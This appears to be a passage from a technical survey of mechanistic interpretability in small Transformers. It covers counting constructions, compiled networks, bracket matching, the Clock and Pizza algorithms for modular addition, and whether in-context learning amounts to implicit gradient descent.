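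The trained attention patterns matched the programs much less often than the sizes did. Only the histogram task with a marker showed a clear match. For reversal, the second-layer head matched the program, but the first-layer head put more weight on the last position instead of attending evenly. The patterns for the other six tasks did not match. These comparisons are based on attention heatmaps, not interventions.

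Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks, adding a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. All three networks reproduced the patterns and reached about 99 per cent accuracy or more. One task was the double histogram, for which ordinary training had produced different patterns in networks of the predicted size. So networks could implement the program's mechanism for this task, but they didn't learn it without the penalty.

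### Comparing tokens by attention

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) gives explicit weights for two ways of counting. Its networks have one attention head followed by an MLP with one hidden layer, and they receive no positional information. In the main experiments, every sequence has $L = 10$ tokens from an alphabet of $T = 32$. The two sizes that matter are the dimension $d$ of each token's vector and the number of neurons $p$ in the hidden layer.

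In *relation-based counting*, attention compares the tokens. The simplest version uses linear attention and a start marker. If $d \ge T$, every token $t$ can have a vector $e_t$ of length one at right angles to all the others. The marker's vector $e_{\text{start}}$ is the sum of all the token vectors. The dot product of two tokens is then 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, and every token's dot product with the marker is 1. For a token $x$ that occurs $k$ times, the residual stream after attention is

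$$e_x + k\,e_x + e_{\text{start}}.$$

Its dot product with $e_{\text{start}}$ is $1 + k + T$. A single hidden neuron can compute this product and subtract $T + 1$, which leaves the count. The published proof subtracts $T$, so its result is one too high. In the string A B A with the alphabet A, B, C, the dot product for A is $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$, and subtracting 4 gives 2.

With softmax, the marker's share of the attention depends on the count, much as in the RASP program. One hidden neuron is still enough because the output layer only has to distinguish $L$ possible values.

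Linear attention can also count without a marker. If the same extra direction is added to every token's vector, the attention output along that direction grows by a fixed amount with each match, and a single neuron can read off the total. This doesn't work with softmax because the attention weights always add up to one, so the output along the shared direction is the same whatever the count.

### Keeping an inventory in the MLP

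In *inventory-based counting*, the MLP compares the tokens. Attention can use the same weight, $1/L$, for every position, whatever the sequence contains. If token $t$ occurs $k_t$ times, the residual stream at a position holding $x$ becomes

$$e_x + \frac1L\sum_t k_t\,e_t.$$

The MLP has one hidden neuron for each token in the alphabet. Neuron $t$ takes the dot product of its input with $e_t$, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. For the current token $x$, this gives $1 + k_x/L - 1 = k_x/L$. For any other token, the value before ReLU is $k_t/L - 1$, which cannot be positive, so ReLU sets it to zero.

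For the final A in A B A, the vector is $\frac53 e_A + \frac13 e_B$. The neuron for A outputs $\frac53 - 1 = \frac23$, and the neurons for B and C output zero. Multiplying $\frac23$ by the sequence length, 3, gives A's count of 2.

The residual connection is essential here because it carries the current token's identity past the averaging step. The hidden layer also has to store the whole alphabet, so it needs at least $T$ neurons.

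The constructions require the following sizes when the token vectors are at right angles to each other:

| Attention | Start marker | Strategy | Dimensions $d$ | Hidden neurons $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | with or without | relation-based | at least $T$ | at least 1 |
| Softmax | with | relation-based | at least $T$ | at least 1 |
| Softmax | without | inventory-based | at least $T$ | at least $T$ |
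| Fixed weights | without | inventory-based | at least $T$ | at least $T$ |

The softmax row without a marker is consistent with the RASP program, which uses two heads in that case. The inventory measures the fraction of the sequence that a token makes up, which determines the count only if every sequence has the same length. Weiss and colleagues used sequences of varying length.

### Which strategy trained networks use

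Behrens and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of 14 values of $d$ and 14 values of $p$, from 1 to 128. With at least 32 dimensions, the networks in the first two rows of the table could count almost perfectly with a single hidden neuron, while those in the last two rows needed about 32 or more to come close to perfect accuracy. This is fairly strong evidence about the strategy, because one neuron cannot hold an inventory of 32 tokens.

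They also looked inside individual networks. One softmax network with a marker and two hidden neurons was 99.9 per cent accurate, and its attention to the marker varied with the count. To find out what the MLP responded to, they fed the MLP artificial mixtures of token vectors and the marker's vector. The predicted count depended on the amount of marker in the mixture but not on which other tokens it contained.

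Unlike the head in the construction, this network's head gave *less* attention to matching tokens than to different ones. With a fixed sequence length, more matches therefore leave a larger share of attention for the marker, whereas in the construction they leave a smaller share. Despite this reversal, the head still compares tokens and the MLP still reads the marker's share. A search for a head that attends strongly to matching tokens would have missed this one.

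Two networks without a marker behaved like inventories. In the one with fixed attention weights, each position gave a weight of about 0.16 to itself and 0.09 to every other position, close to the uniform 0.1 in the construction. When the MLPs received artificial mixtures of three tokens, their predictions depended mainly on the amount of the token that also arrived through the residual connection.

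Behrens and colleagues could not determine which strategy a network uses when it is large enough for an inventory and can also compare tokens by attention. They examined the singular values of the MLP's first weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to different input directions. Networks limited to the inventory had 32 large values, one for each token. Networks that could use either strategy often had one value much larger than the rest, but also a small drop after the 32nd, which could indicate a mixture. A more direct test would be to keep only the strongest direction and check whether the network can still count.

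Trained networks could also succeed with fewer dimensions than tokens. The vectors then overlap, but counts are whole numbers, so small errors do no harm. A sharp softmax helps by almost eliminating attention to tokens that differ. Using binary codes for the tokens, Behrens and colleagues construct softmax networks with

$$d = \lceil\log_2(T+1)\rceil + 2,$$

which is 8 for 32 tokens. The smallest networks that trained successfully were close to this size. With even sharper attention, the researchers could build a working network by hand with only four dimensions, but training never found one. They suspect that the numerical precision it requires makes it hard to learn.

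### Compiling programs into weights

RASP specifies the heads and layers but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces the weights. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head, then arranges them into layers in the right order. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

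For counting, the compiler produces one attention layer and one MLP. It multiplies the attention scores by 100, so that softmax gives almost no weight to positions the program has not selected. The marker's share of the attention has only a limited set of possible values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the MLP can map each value to its count.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because their mechanism is known. In the counting network, for example, the head outputs $1/(1+w)$, and the count $w$ appears as a plain number only after the MLP. If a nonlinear probe finds $w$ in the head's output, the probe itself must be converting $1/(1+w)$ to $w$. Researchers can also check whether an automatic search for the important heads and MLPs finds the ones that the program uses.

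Compiled weights are unusually easy to interpret. Most of them are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, while trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. Failure on compiled networks can also be misleading, since a good method might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

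In one of their experiments, training a single matrix was enough to change a compiled mechanism. They froze the compiled weights and trained a matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. A compressed sorting network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

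### More realistic networks with known circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to get more realistic weights without losing the known mechanism. The benchmark contains 86 small Transformers, 85 of which they trained to follow programs compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

The training method uses *interchange interventions*, which replace an internal activation with the corresponding one from a different input. Suppose a counting network is processing A B A, and we replace the head's output at the last A with its output from a string that contains three As. The program would then output 3 instead of 2, so training rewards the network for outputting 3 as well.

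An earlier version of this method applied such swaps only to the parts of the network that had a role in the program. Gupta and colleagues found that the remaining heads and MLPs could still affect the answer, so they added a second penalty for any change in the answer when training swaps the activations of those parts. With this penalty, only the parts with a role affected the answer when the researchers swapped activations or replaced them with their averages. Other parts still had an effect when the researchers set activations to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the known circuits are not entirely accurate, but they note that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

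The resulting networks were more realistic in two respects. In an example task, their weights had a similar distribution to those of an ordinarily trained network. In 11 tasks, the behavior of ACDC, a circuit-finding method, was also closer to its behavior on ordinary networks when it was run on these networks than when it was run on compiled ones. However, the networks are still small, and each performs only one task.

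On 16 of the benchmark's networks, ACDC did better than Subnetwork Probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), whereas an earlier comparison had found little difference between them. ACDC intervenes on the network, while Subnetwork Probing uses gradients. But the benchmark's networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, so part of ACDC's advantage may come from the training method. Another gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

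InterpBench makes tests of interpretability methods more realistic, but it can't show whether ordinary training would produce the same roles, because its training method imposes them. The histogram results suggest that ordinary training might not, since a network may count with an inventory, depending on its size and type of attention, even though a RASP program would compare tokens by attention.

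### Short programs and longer inputs

A program might still predict whether a network will learn a task, even if the network solves it differently. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a conjecture of this kind about *length generalisation*, the ability to handle longer inputs than those seen in training. They use RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP in which each position can only draw on itself and earlier ones. A Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs, they suggest, if

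- one Transformer can solve the task at every length,
- a simple RASP-L program describes that solution, and
- the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

The inventory construction shows why the last condition matters. Suppose a softmax network without a marker learns to count from sequences of 10 tokens. A token that occurs twice makes up a fifth of the sequence, so the network learns to output 2 for that proportion. In a sequence of 20 tokens, it would also output 2 for a token that occurs four times. Training on varied lengths would penalise this solution. The RASP program with a marker works at any length.

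Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on a range of tasks. One was counting up from one number to another, so a prompt with 2 and 5 should produce 2, 3, 4, 5. The program only has to look up the most recent number, stop if it is the endpoint and otherwise add one. A network trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers handled sequences of 100 almost perfectly. Across the tasks they selected, networks generalised well to inputs 10 tokens longer than those in training when the task had a short RASP-L program, and did not otherwise.

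The weakness of this comparison is that a task counted as hard if Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program for it, and their failure to write one doesn't prove that none exists. Their experiments with different formats are more convincing. Parity and addition are normally hard, but networks trained from scratch did generalise when the researchers changed the input and the intermediate steps so that a short program existed. A badly chosen format for the intermediate steps also made an easy task harder.

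The choice of language matters as much as the length of the program. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) gives a short RASP program for copying a string. But a language model has to write the copy one token at a time after the original, and the conjecture then distinguishes strings of unique tokens from strings with repeats. An induction head can copy unique tokens by finding the latest token in the original and copying the one after it, but when tokens repeat, several positions can match. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) accordingly lists copying unique tokens among the tasks that generalise, and copying in general among those that don't and have no known RASP-L program.

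The same paper extends the idea to tasks that a network can solve by repeating a RASP-L program, with more repetitions for longer inputs. It gives such solutions for copying, parity and addition, and reports that looped Transformers with an adjustable number of steps generalised better than the baselines. This result supports the link between program structure and generalisation, but the method requires a different architecture and a suitable number of steps for each input.

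*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that although a small Transformer might find a short program by chance, a large one with random initial weights would probably mix many computations together, so a task with a short program would not necessarily be easy to learn. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Altabaa and colleagues' C-RASP results are some indirect evidence against it, but they come from small networks, so they don't settle what happens in large ones.

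Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that trained weights will resemble compiled ones. They did find some evidence that their networks follow the expected algorithm when counting upwards. The distinction between behaviour and weights matters for the double histogram, which the networks learned at the size predicted from the program but with different attention patterns.

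## Bracket matching and modular addition, which several constructions solve

A network can count tokens by comparing them with attention or by keeping an inventory in its MLP, and the two methods need networks of different sizes. Bracket matching and modular addition are harder cases because networks of one fixed size can solve either task in several ways. For bracket matching, theorists have worked out which attention scores allow a correct answer, and the range is very wide. For modular addition, researchers have found at least two algorithms in trained networks of nearly the same design.

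### Matching brackets by counting depth

A string of brackets is well nested if every closing bracket has the same type as the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. For example, `[()]` is well nested and `([)]` is not. The textbook algorithm for checking this puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and takes the top one off when a closing bracket arrives. The height of the stack, called the *depth*, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded bracket language $\mathrm{Dyck}_{k,D}$ allows $k$ types of bracket and a depth of at most $D$.

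Researchers usually train a network to predict the next bracket. Any opening bracket can come next unless the depth has reached $D$, but only one type of closing bracket can. To predict that type, the network has to find the last unmatched opening bracket.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, give a two-layer construction for this. A head in the first layer attends evenly to the string so far and averages $+1$ for each opening bracket and $-1$ for each closing one. At position $i$ with depth $d$, the result is $d/i$. The MLP and layer normalisation remove the factor $1/i$ and store the depth as a direction:

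$$\mathbf d = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

The second layer needs directions because a dot product of plain numbers can't test for equality. With plain numbers, a head meant to attend to depth 2 would attend more to depth 3, since $2\times 3$ is more than $2\times 2$. The dot product of two directions is largest when they are the same.

In the second layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

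$$20D^2\,\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf d_j + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j,$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The head attends only to the position with the highest score, which is the latest opening bracket at the current depth. For the string `([()` with $D = 3$, leaving out the start marker, the numbers are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
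| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` |
| First head's average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from position 4 | 171.8 | 182.5 | 168.9 | 181.0 |

Position 2 gets the most attention, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. If a trained model uses this construction, it should have a first-layer head that attends evenly and a second-layer head that attends sharply to the top of the stack.

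Yao and colleagues also give a construction with $D+1$ layers that does not count depth. In each of the first $D$ layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side. Matching brackets cancel, so the next layer can match the pair around them. In `[()]`, the first layer removes the round brackets and the second removes the square ones. The final layer checks whether any bracket is still unmatched or was paired with one of the wrong type.

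Yao and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets. Networks that received each position as a single number, as in the constructions, predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on strings up to twice as long. Networks with standard position encodings did much worse on the longer strings. This supports the choice of position encoding, but it doesn't show that any head looks up the top of the stack. Evidence for that role came from *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020), which found attention maps in trained networks that were compatible with a stack. Yao and colleagues offer their construction as an explanation of those maps.

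### The condition on attention scores

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what the second layer has to do in any correct solution. They assumed that the first layer's output $e$ at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Under mild further conditions, a two-layer network that predicts optimally at every length must then satisfy

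$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

for every matching pair of brackets and any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that attend to them. In words, an opening bracket may score higher or lower than its partner, but the gap has to be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. Wen and colleagues call this the *balance condition*.

The proof works by adding brackets that should make no difference. Inserting `()` into a string doesn't change which closing bracket comes next, and neither does inserting it a thousand times. If each pair added something to the attention output, a thousand pairs would drown out everything else, and after layer normalisation the MLP could no longer tell which bracket was still open. The two contributions must therefore cancel:

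$$\exp(s_{\text{open}})\,v_{\text{open}} + \exp(s_{\text{close}})\,v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

where $s$ is a score and $v$ a value, with its mean removed. The values don't depend on which bracket is attending, so the gap between the scores can't depend on it either.

Wen and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient if the first layer's outputs are different enough and the MLP is large enough. The condition restricts only the gap between partners, so it allows almost any attention pattern. Setting every score to zero satisfies it, so a network can match brackets while attending evenly to everything.

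In that network, the third and fourth brackets of `([()` have opposite values and cancel. The attention output is the sum of one vector for `(` at depth 1 and another for `[` at depth 2. The MLP, rather than the attention head, then finds the top of the stack by picking out the deeper bracket. The proof uses a six-layer MLP for this, but the solution also works in practice. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed at uniform reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

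### How much trained attention patterns vary

Wen and colleagues studied which solutions training finds by training two-layer networks, with one head per layer, on strings with two types of bracket nested up to 4 deep. All the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. Most of their second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random seed, learning rate and position encoding.

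The researchers measured how much two networks' attention differed by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Averaged over 40 random starts, the total was 2.20 for networks with a position encoding and 2.27 for those without. Purely random attention patterns gave 2.85. When the first layer was fixed to supply only bracket type and depth, the total fell to 0.24, so much of the variation seems to depend on what the first layer passes on.

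The random baseline is far below the maximum possible difference. Two heads that each put all their weight on a different position would differ by 2 at every position in the string, and the test string had 16 brackets. A total of 2.2 means that the networks disagreed about as much as fairly diffuse random patterns do. If the networks all attended sharply to the top of the stack, the total would be close to zero.

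The balance condition predicted behaviour better than the stack did. Among networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, those with larger violations of the condition were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500. Wen and colleagues then penalised networks during training if adding matched brackets to the front of a string changed their predictions. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. But it doesn't isolate the effect of balanced attention, because it directly rewards the network for ignoring matched brackets, which is most of what long strings require.

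### Why a single component can mislead

Wen and colleagues also prove that a large Transformer with random weights almost always contains a good approximation of any given smaller one, and that setting some of the weights to zero uncovers it. In the resulting network, many layers only pass their input along, and these layers can sit at any depth. So for any single weight matrix chosen in advance, we can uncover two networks that compute different functions but agree on every entry of that matrix.

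This means we can't, in general, identify a function from one matrix. This limit doesn't affect comparisons of all the key-query and output-value products together, like the one von Oswald and colleagues made for a single layer.

An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it has nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, a one-layer network learned to copy its input, a string of brackets, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Its head attended only to closing brackets, but copying needs no information from other positions, because the residual stream already holds the token at each one.

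### A hand-written specification for one trained network

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared a written-out algorithm with a trained network in much more detail. The network has two layers, each with four heads and 256 MLP neurons. It reads three types of bracket and outputs the current token, the depth and whether the string has been valid so far.

McCann's hand-written specification used three heads and 15 neurons. The trained network had a head that counts depth, but in a different slot than specified. That head attended almost evenly, like the first-layer head of Yao and colleagues, and removing it did more damage than removing any other head. But the training objective explicitly rewarded reporting depth, so this is weak evidence about networks that only predict the next bracket. The rest of the specification was much too compact. An automatic circuit search kept six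 of the eight heads, and the trained network used all 256 neurons in each layer.

McCann, an independent researcher, then replaced the hand-written specification with a "constructive" one, made up of the trained network's own weights with a role written next to each part. As McCann acknowledges, comparing this specification with the network tests very little. The weights are the same, and a mathematical identity guarantees that the predicted effects of removing each component match. The one substantive test compares the network's outputs with the right answers, and the network's error was 1.74 times the threshold set in advance. None of this checks whether the written roles are correct. Taken literally, they can't be complete, because they describe comparing each closing bracket with the nearest opening bracket of its own type, a rule that would accept `([)]`.

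The comparison between networks is more informative. McCann trained four more networks with the same input and output weights as the first, then matched up their heads and neurons as closely as possible. The networks' outputs agreed well, but the effects of removing a component from the first network correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the others. This suggests that the networks divide the computation differently among their components. But the correlations cover only ten components, and some of the disagreement could come from matching the wrong heads.

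The paper's title refers to its explanation that the networks differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. If they differed only by a rotation, their weights would be equivalent, but even the best rotation McCann found left large differences between the weights. The main evidence for the explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features. An autoencoder trained on one network failed on the others until McCann rotated their activations, after which it explained about 98 per cent of the variance. But it also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance. The success after rotation is therefore better evidence of similar overall statistics than of shared features.

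### Adding numbers by rotating them

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, $p$ is 12, so $8 + 6$ gives 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on this task with $p = 59$. In the two networks they studied most closely, the learned vectors for the numbers lay on circles. A circle places the number $a$ at the point

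$$(\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, this is an ordinary clock face, with $0$ at an angle of zero and 30 degrees between neighbours.

On that circle, 8 is at 240 degrees, or $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and 6 is at 180 degrees, or $(-1, 0)$. The standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give

$$\cos(240^\circ + 180^\circ) = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5,$$

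$$\sin(240^\circ + 180^\circ) = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87.$$

The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. Adding the second number has rotated the first one past the top of the clock to the answer. To choose an output, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate $c$, which gives $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours.

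This is the *Clock* algorithm. Zhong and colleagues credit Nanda, Chan and colleagues with discovering it in a trained Transformer, which they reverse-engineered and which was much like one that Zhong and colleagues studied. The algorithm must multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the tokens.

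### Adding numbers without multiplying them

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention weights were constant, so its attention could add the two vectors but not multiply them. It learned the task with a different method, which they call the *Pizza* algorithm.

Attention first finds the midpoint of the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this is $(-0.75, -0.43)$, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. $1 + 1$ also equals 2, and its midpoint is directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Doubling the angle brings both to 60 degrees, which is the angle for 2.

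The MLP can approximate the doubling with absolute values, and it can build an absolute value from two ReLU neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In the simplest version, a midpoint $(x, y)$ becomes

$$\Bigl(|x| - |y|,\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\bigl(|x+y| - |x-y|\bigr)\Bigr).$$

For 8 and 6, the result is $(0.32, 0.61)$, at an angle of about 63 degrees. The closest number is 2. The trained network used a more complicated sum of the same kind.

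Pizza has a weakness that Clock doesn't share. Its score for a candidate is approximately

$$\Bigl|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The network compensated by using several circles with different values of $k$, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. It was 32.8 per cent accurate with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, and it made no errors with all six.

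The extra factor also let Zhong and colleagues test which formula fits the network better. After isolating each of three circles, they compared all of the network's output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

They also found that the network's outputs responded in the same way to small changes in either number, as they would under the Pizza algorithm but not under Clock. This is weaker evidence, because with constant attention the network processes the two numbers almost alike, whatever the MLP does afterwards.

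Outputs that fit the Clock formula wouldn't show that attention does the multiplying, because an MLP that squares its inputs could produce the same outputs from midpoints. Squaring doubles the midpoint's angle exactly, and for 8 and 6 the point $2(x^2 - y^2,\ 2xy)$ is $(0.75, 1.30)$. On a second circle with twice the value of $k$, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is $(0.25, 0.43)$. Subtracting this from the first point leaves $(0.5, 0.87)$, which is exactly the Clock result, and the same calculation works for every pair. This hand-built network has the outputs of Clock, but its attention averages and its MLP multiplies, as in Pizza. Forcing the attention weights to be equal would distinguish it from a network in which attention multiplies.

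The trained Pizza network contained something similar. Each of its three main circles had a companion circle that was most useful for pairs on which the main circle failed, but the companions had little effect on the final predictions.

### What decides which algorithm appears

Constant attention rules out Clock in its usual form, so this network predictably learned something else. To study less extreme cases, Zhong and colleagues mixed each network's own attention weights with constant ones. The *attention rate* sets the mix, from 0 (all constant) to 1 (only the network's own weights).

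Zhong and colleagues classified hundreds of circular one-layer networks by their output scores and their response to changes in each input number. At a fixed width, networks with a low attention rate mostly learned Pizza and those with a high rate mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards higher attention rates. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

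The boundary does not apply to networks that fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use to future work.

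### One abstract algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum on the clock face leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it is 2, 6 or 10, so it must be 2, the only number on both lists.

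This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but a circle can provide an approximate remainder. With $k = 15$, the 59 numbers go round the circle 15 times, or once every 3.93 numbers. Neurons that use this circle and respond strongly to a number $a$ also respond strongly to $a + 4$ and $a - 4$. They therefore support roughly every fourth answer, and neurons that use other circles narrow the choice.

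The paper finds this pattern in the neurons and outputs of one of the Pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues. A Clock network shows the same pattern. When the inputs are renumbered so that each circle goes round only once, the Pizza neurons also look identical to simple neurons. The published comparison shows only one neuron from each of three groups, so it illustrates the claim but is a weak test of it.

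The two accounts are compatible because they describe different steps. The remainder theorem explains how a network combines several circles, while Clock and Pizza are ways of adding two numbers on one circle. Researchers can treat Clock and Pizza as the same algorithm when explaining why a network needs several circles, but not when explaining what attention contributes. Equalising the attention weights would stop a Clock that multiplies with attention from working, but Pizza would still work.

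### What researchers can still claim

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out one explanation. They trained small MLPs on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and each circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could pass them in different parts of it.

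Two interpretations can fit the same circuit. For example, a neuron might be active only when both of its inputs are active. If "active" stands for true, the neuron computes AND. If "active" stands for false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same neuron computes OR. We can't tell which interpretation is right by measuring that neuron alone. We need to know how the rest of the network uses its output.

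These networks are tiny and have no attention, so we can't tell from the results how many explanations would fit a language model. The results do show that more than one construction can pass the same causal test, so passing should count only against the rivals that would have failed. For example, the output scores of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network are good evidence for Pizza over Clock, but they can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has written down.

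Some claims don't depend on choosing one solution. The balance condition applies to every optimal network in the class Wen and colleagues studied, whether attention or the MLP finds the top of the stack. Researchers can test its main consequence in any trained network by inserting matched brackets and measuring how much the predictions change. They can also report how often each solution appears under stated training conditions, as Zhong and colleagues do, as long as they count the networks they could not classify.

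Claims about single heads need more care. Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of Transformers trained on natural language whose findings seem to conflict on whether heads with readable attention patterns matter most. One study removed heads without changing the rest of the network, and found that the most important heads were mostly hard to interpret. The other removed heads gradually and let the rest adapt, and found that most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what each study meant by importance. Removing a head from a fixed network measures how much that network relies on it, whereas retraining the other heads measures whether the task requires such a head. Retraining may also change what the remaining heads do, so a head's clear role in the smaller network doesn't show that it had that role before.

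## Testing the gradient-descent construction in pretrained language models

Von Oswald and colleagues built their gradient step to explain small networks trained on regression prompts. A much broader claim is that language models trained on ordinary text also learn from their prompts by implicit gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the main case for this claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still reports their account. Their case has since weakened, but most of the evidence against it concerns gradient descent on the language model itself, which the construction does not describe.

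### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai and colleagues start from an old observation about linear layers. Suppose gradient descent trains a layer with initial weights $W_0$ on inputs $x_i$. Each example adds a matrix $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, where $e_i$ is the error signal at the output, already multiplied by the negative learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer gives

$$\Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Bigr)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

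The last sum is linear attention with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues read this equation backwards. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention head and split its output into two parts. One part, $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$, comes from the tokens of the question itself, and the other comes from the examples in the prompt:

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Bigl(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)q.$$

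The examples therefore act like a change to the weights $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. Dai and colleagues call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a task.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the values are gradients. The error signals in the original equation come from a loss, whereas $v_i$ in the reversed one is whatever the value matrix produces. If a token has key 2 and value 3, it changes the head's effective weight by 6, whether or not the 3 is an error signal. As with the identity by Dherin and colleagues, we can always write down a loss that makes the update a gradient step, even if the weights are random. Here that loss is $-\sum_i v_i\cdot(Wk_i)$.

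The head computes the "initial weights" $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ from the question's own tokens, so they change with every question, unlike the weights that fine-tuning starts from. The one-layer construction is more specific, since its values have to be the errors $W_0x_i - y_i$.

### How similar prompting and fine-tuning look

The rest of the case is experimental. Dai and colleagues took two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples. To make the comparison fair, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. They then compared the two resulting models in four ways:

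| What they compared | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
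| Rank correlation of attention to the examples' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

The percentages in the first row are less impressive than they look. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model was 70.5 per cent accurate without examples and 92.7 per cent with them, so adding examples must have corrected at least three quarters of its errors. Any two methods this accurate would share most of their corrections.

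The two methods also differed in accuracy. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 55 per cent with no examples, 64 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent with examples in the prompt. If prompting is a form of fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the fine-tuning used in the experiment.

Random numbers are a weak baseline for the last row, because prompting and fine-tuning both rank the same tokens using vectors from nearly the same model. Some agreement would be likely even if the two methods worked differently.

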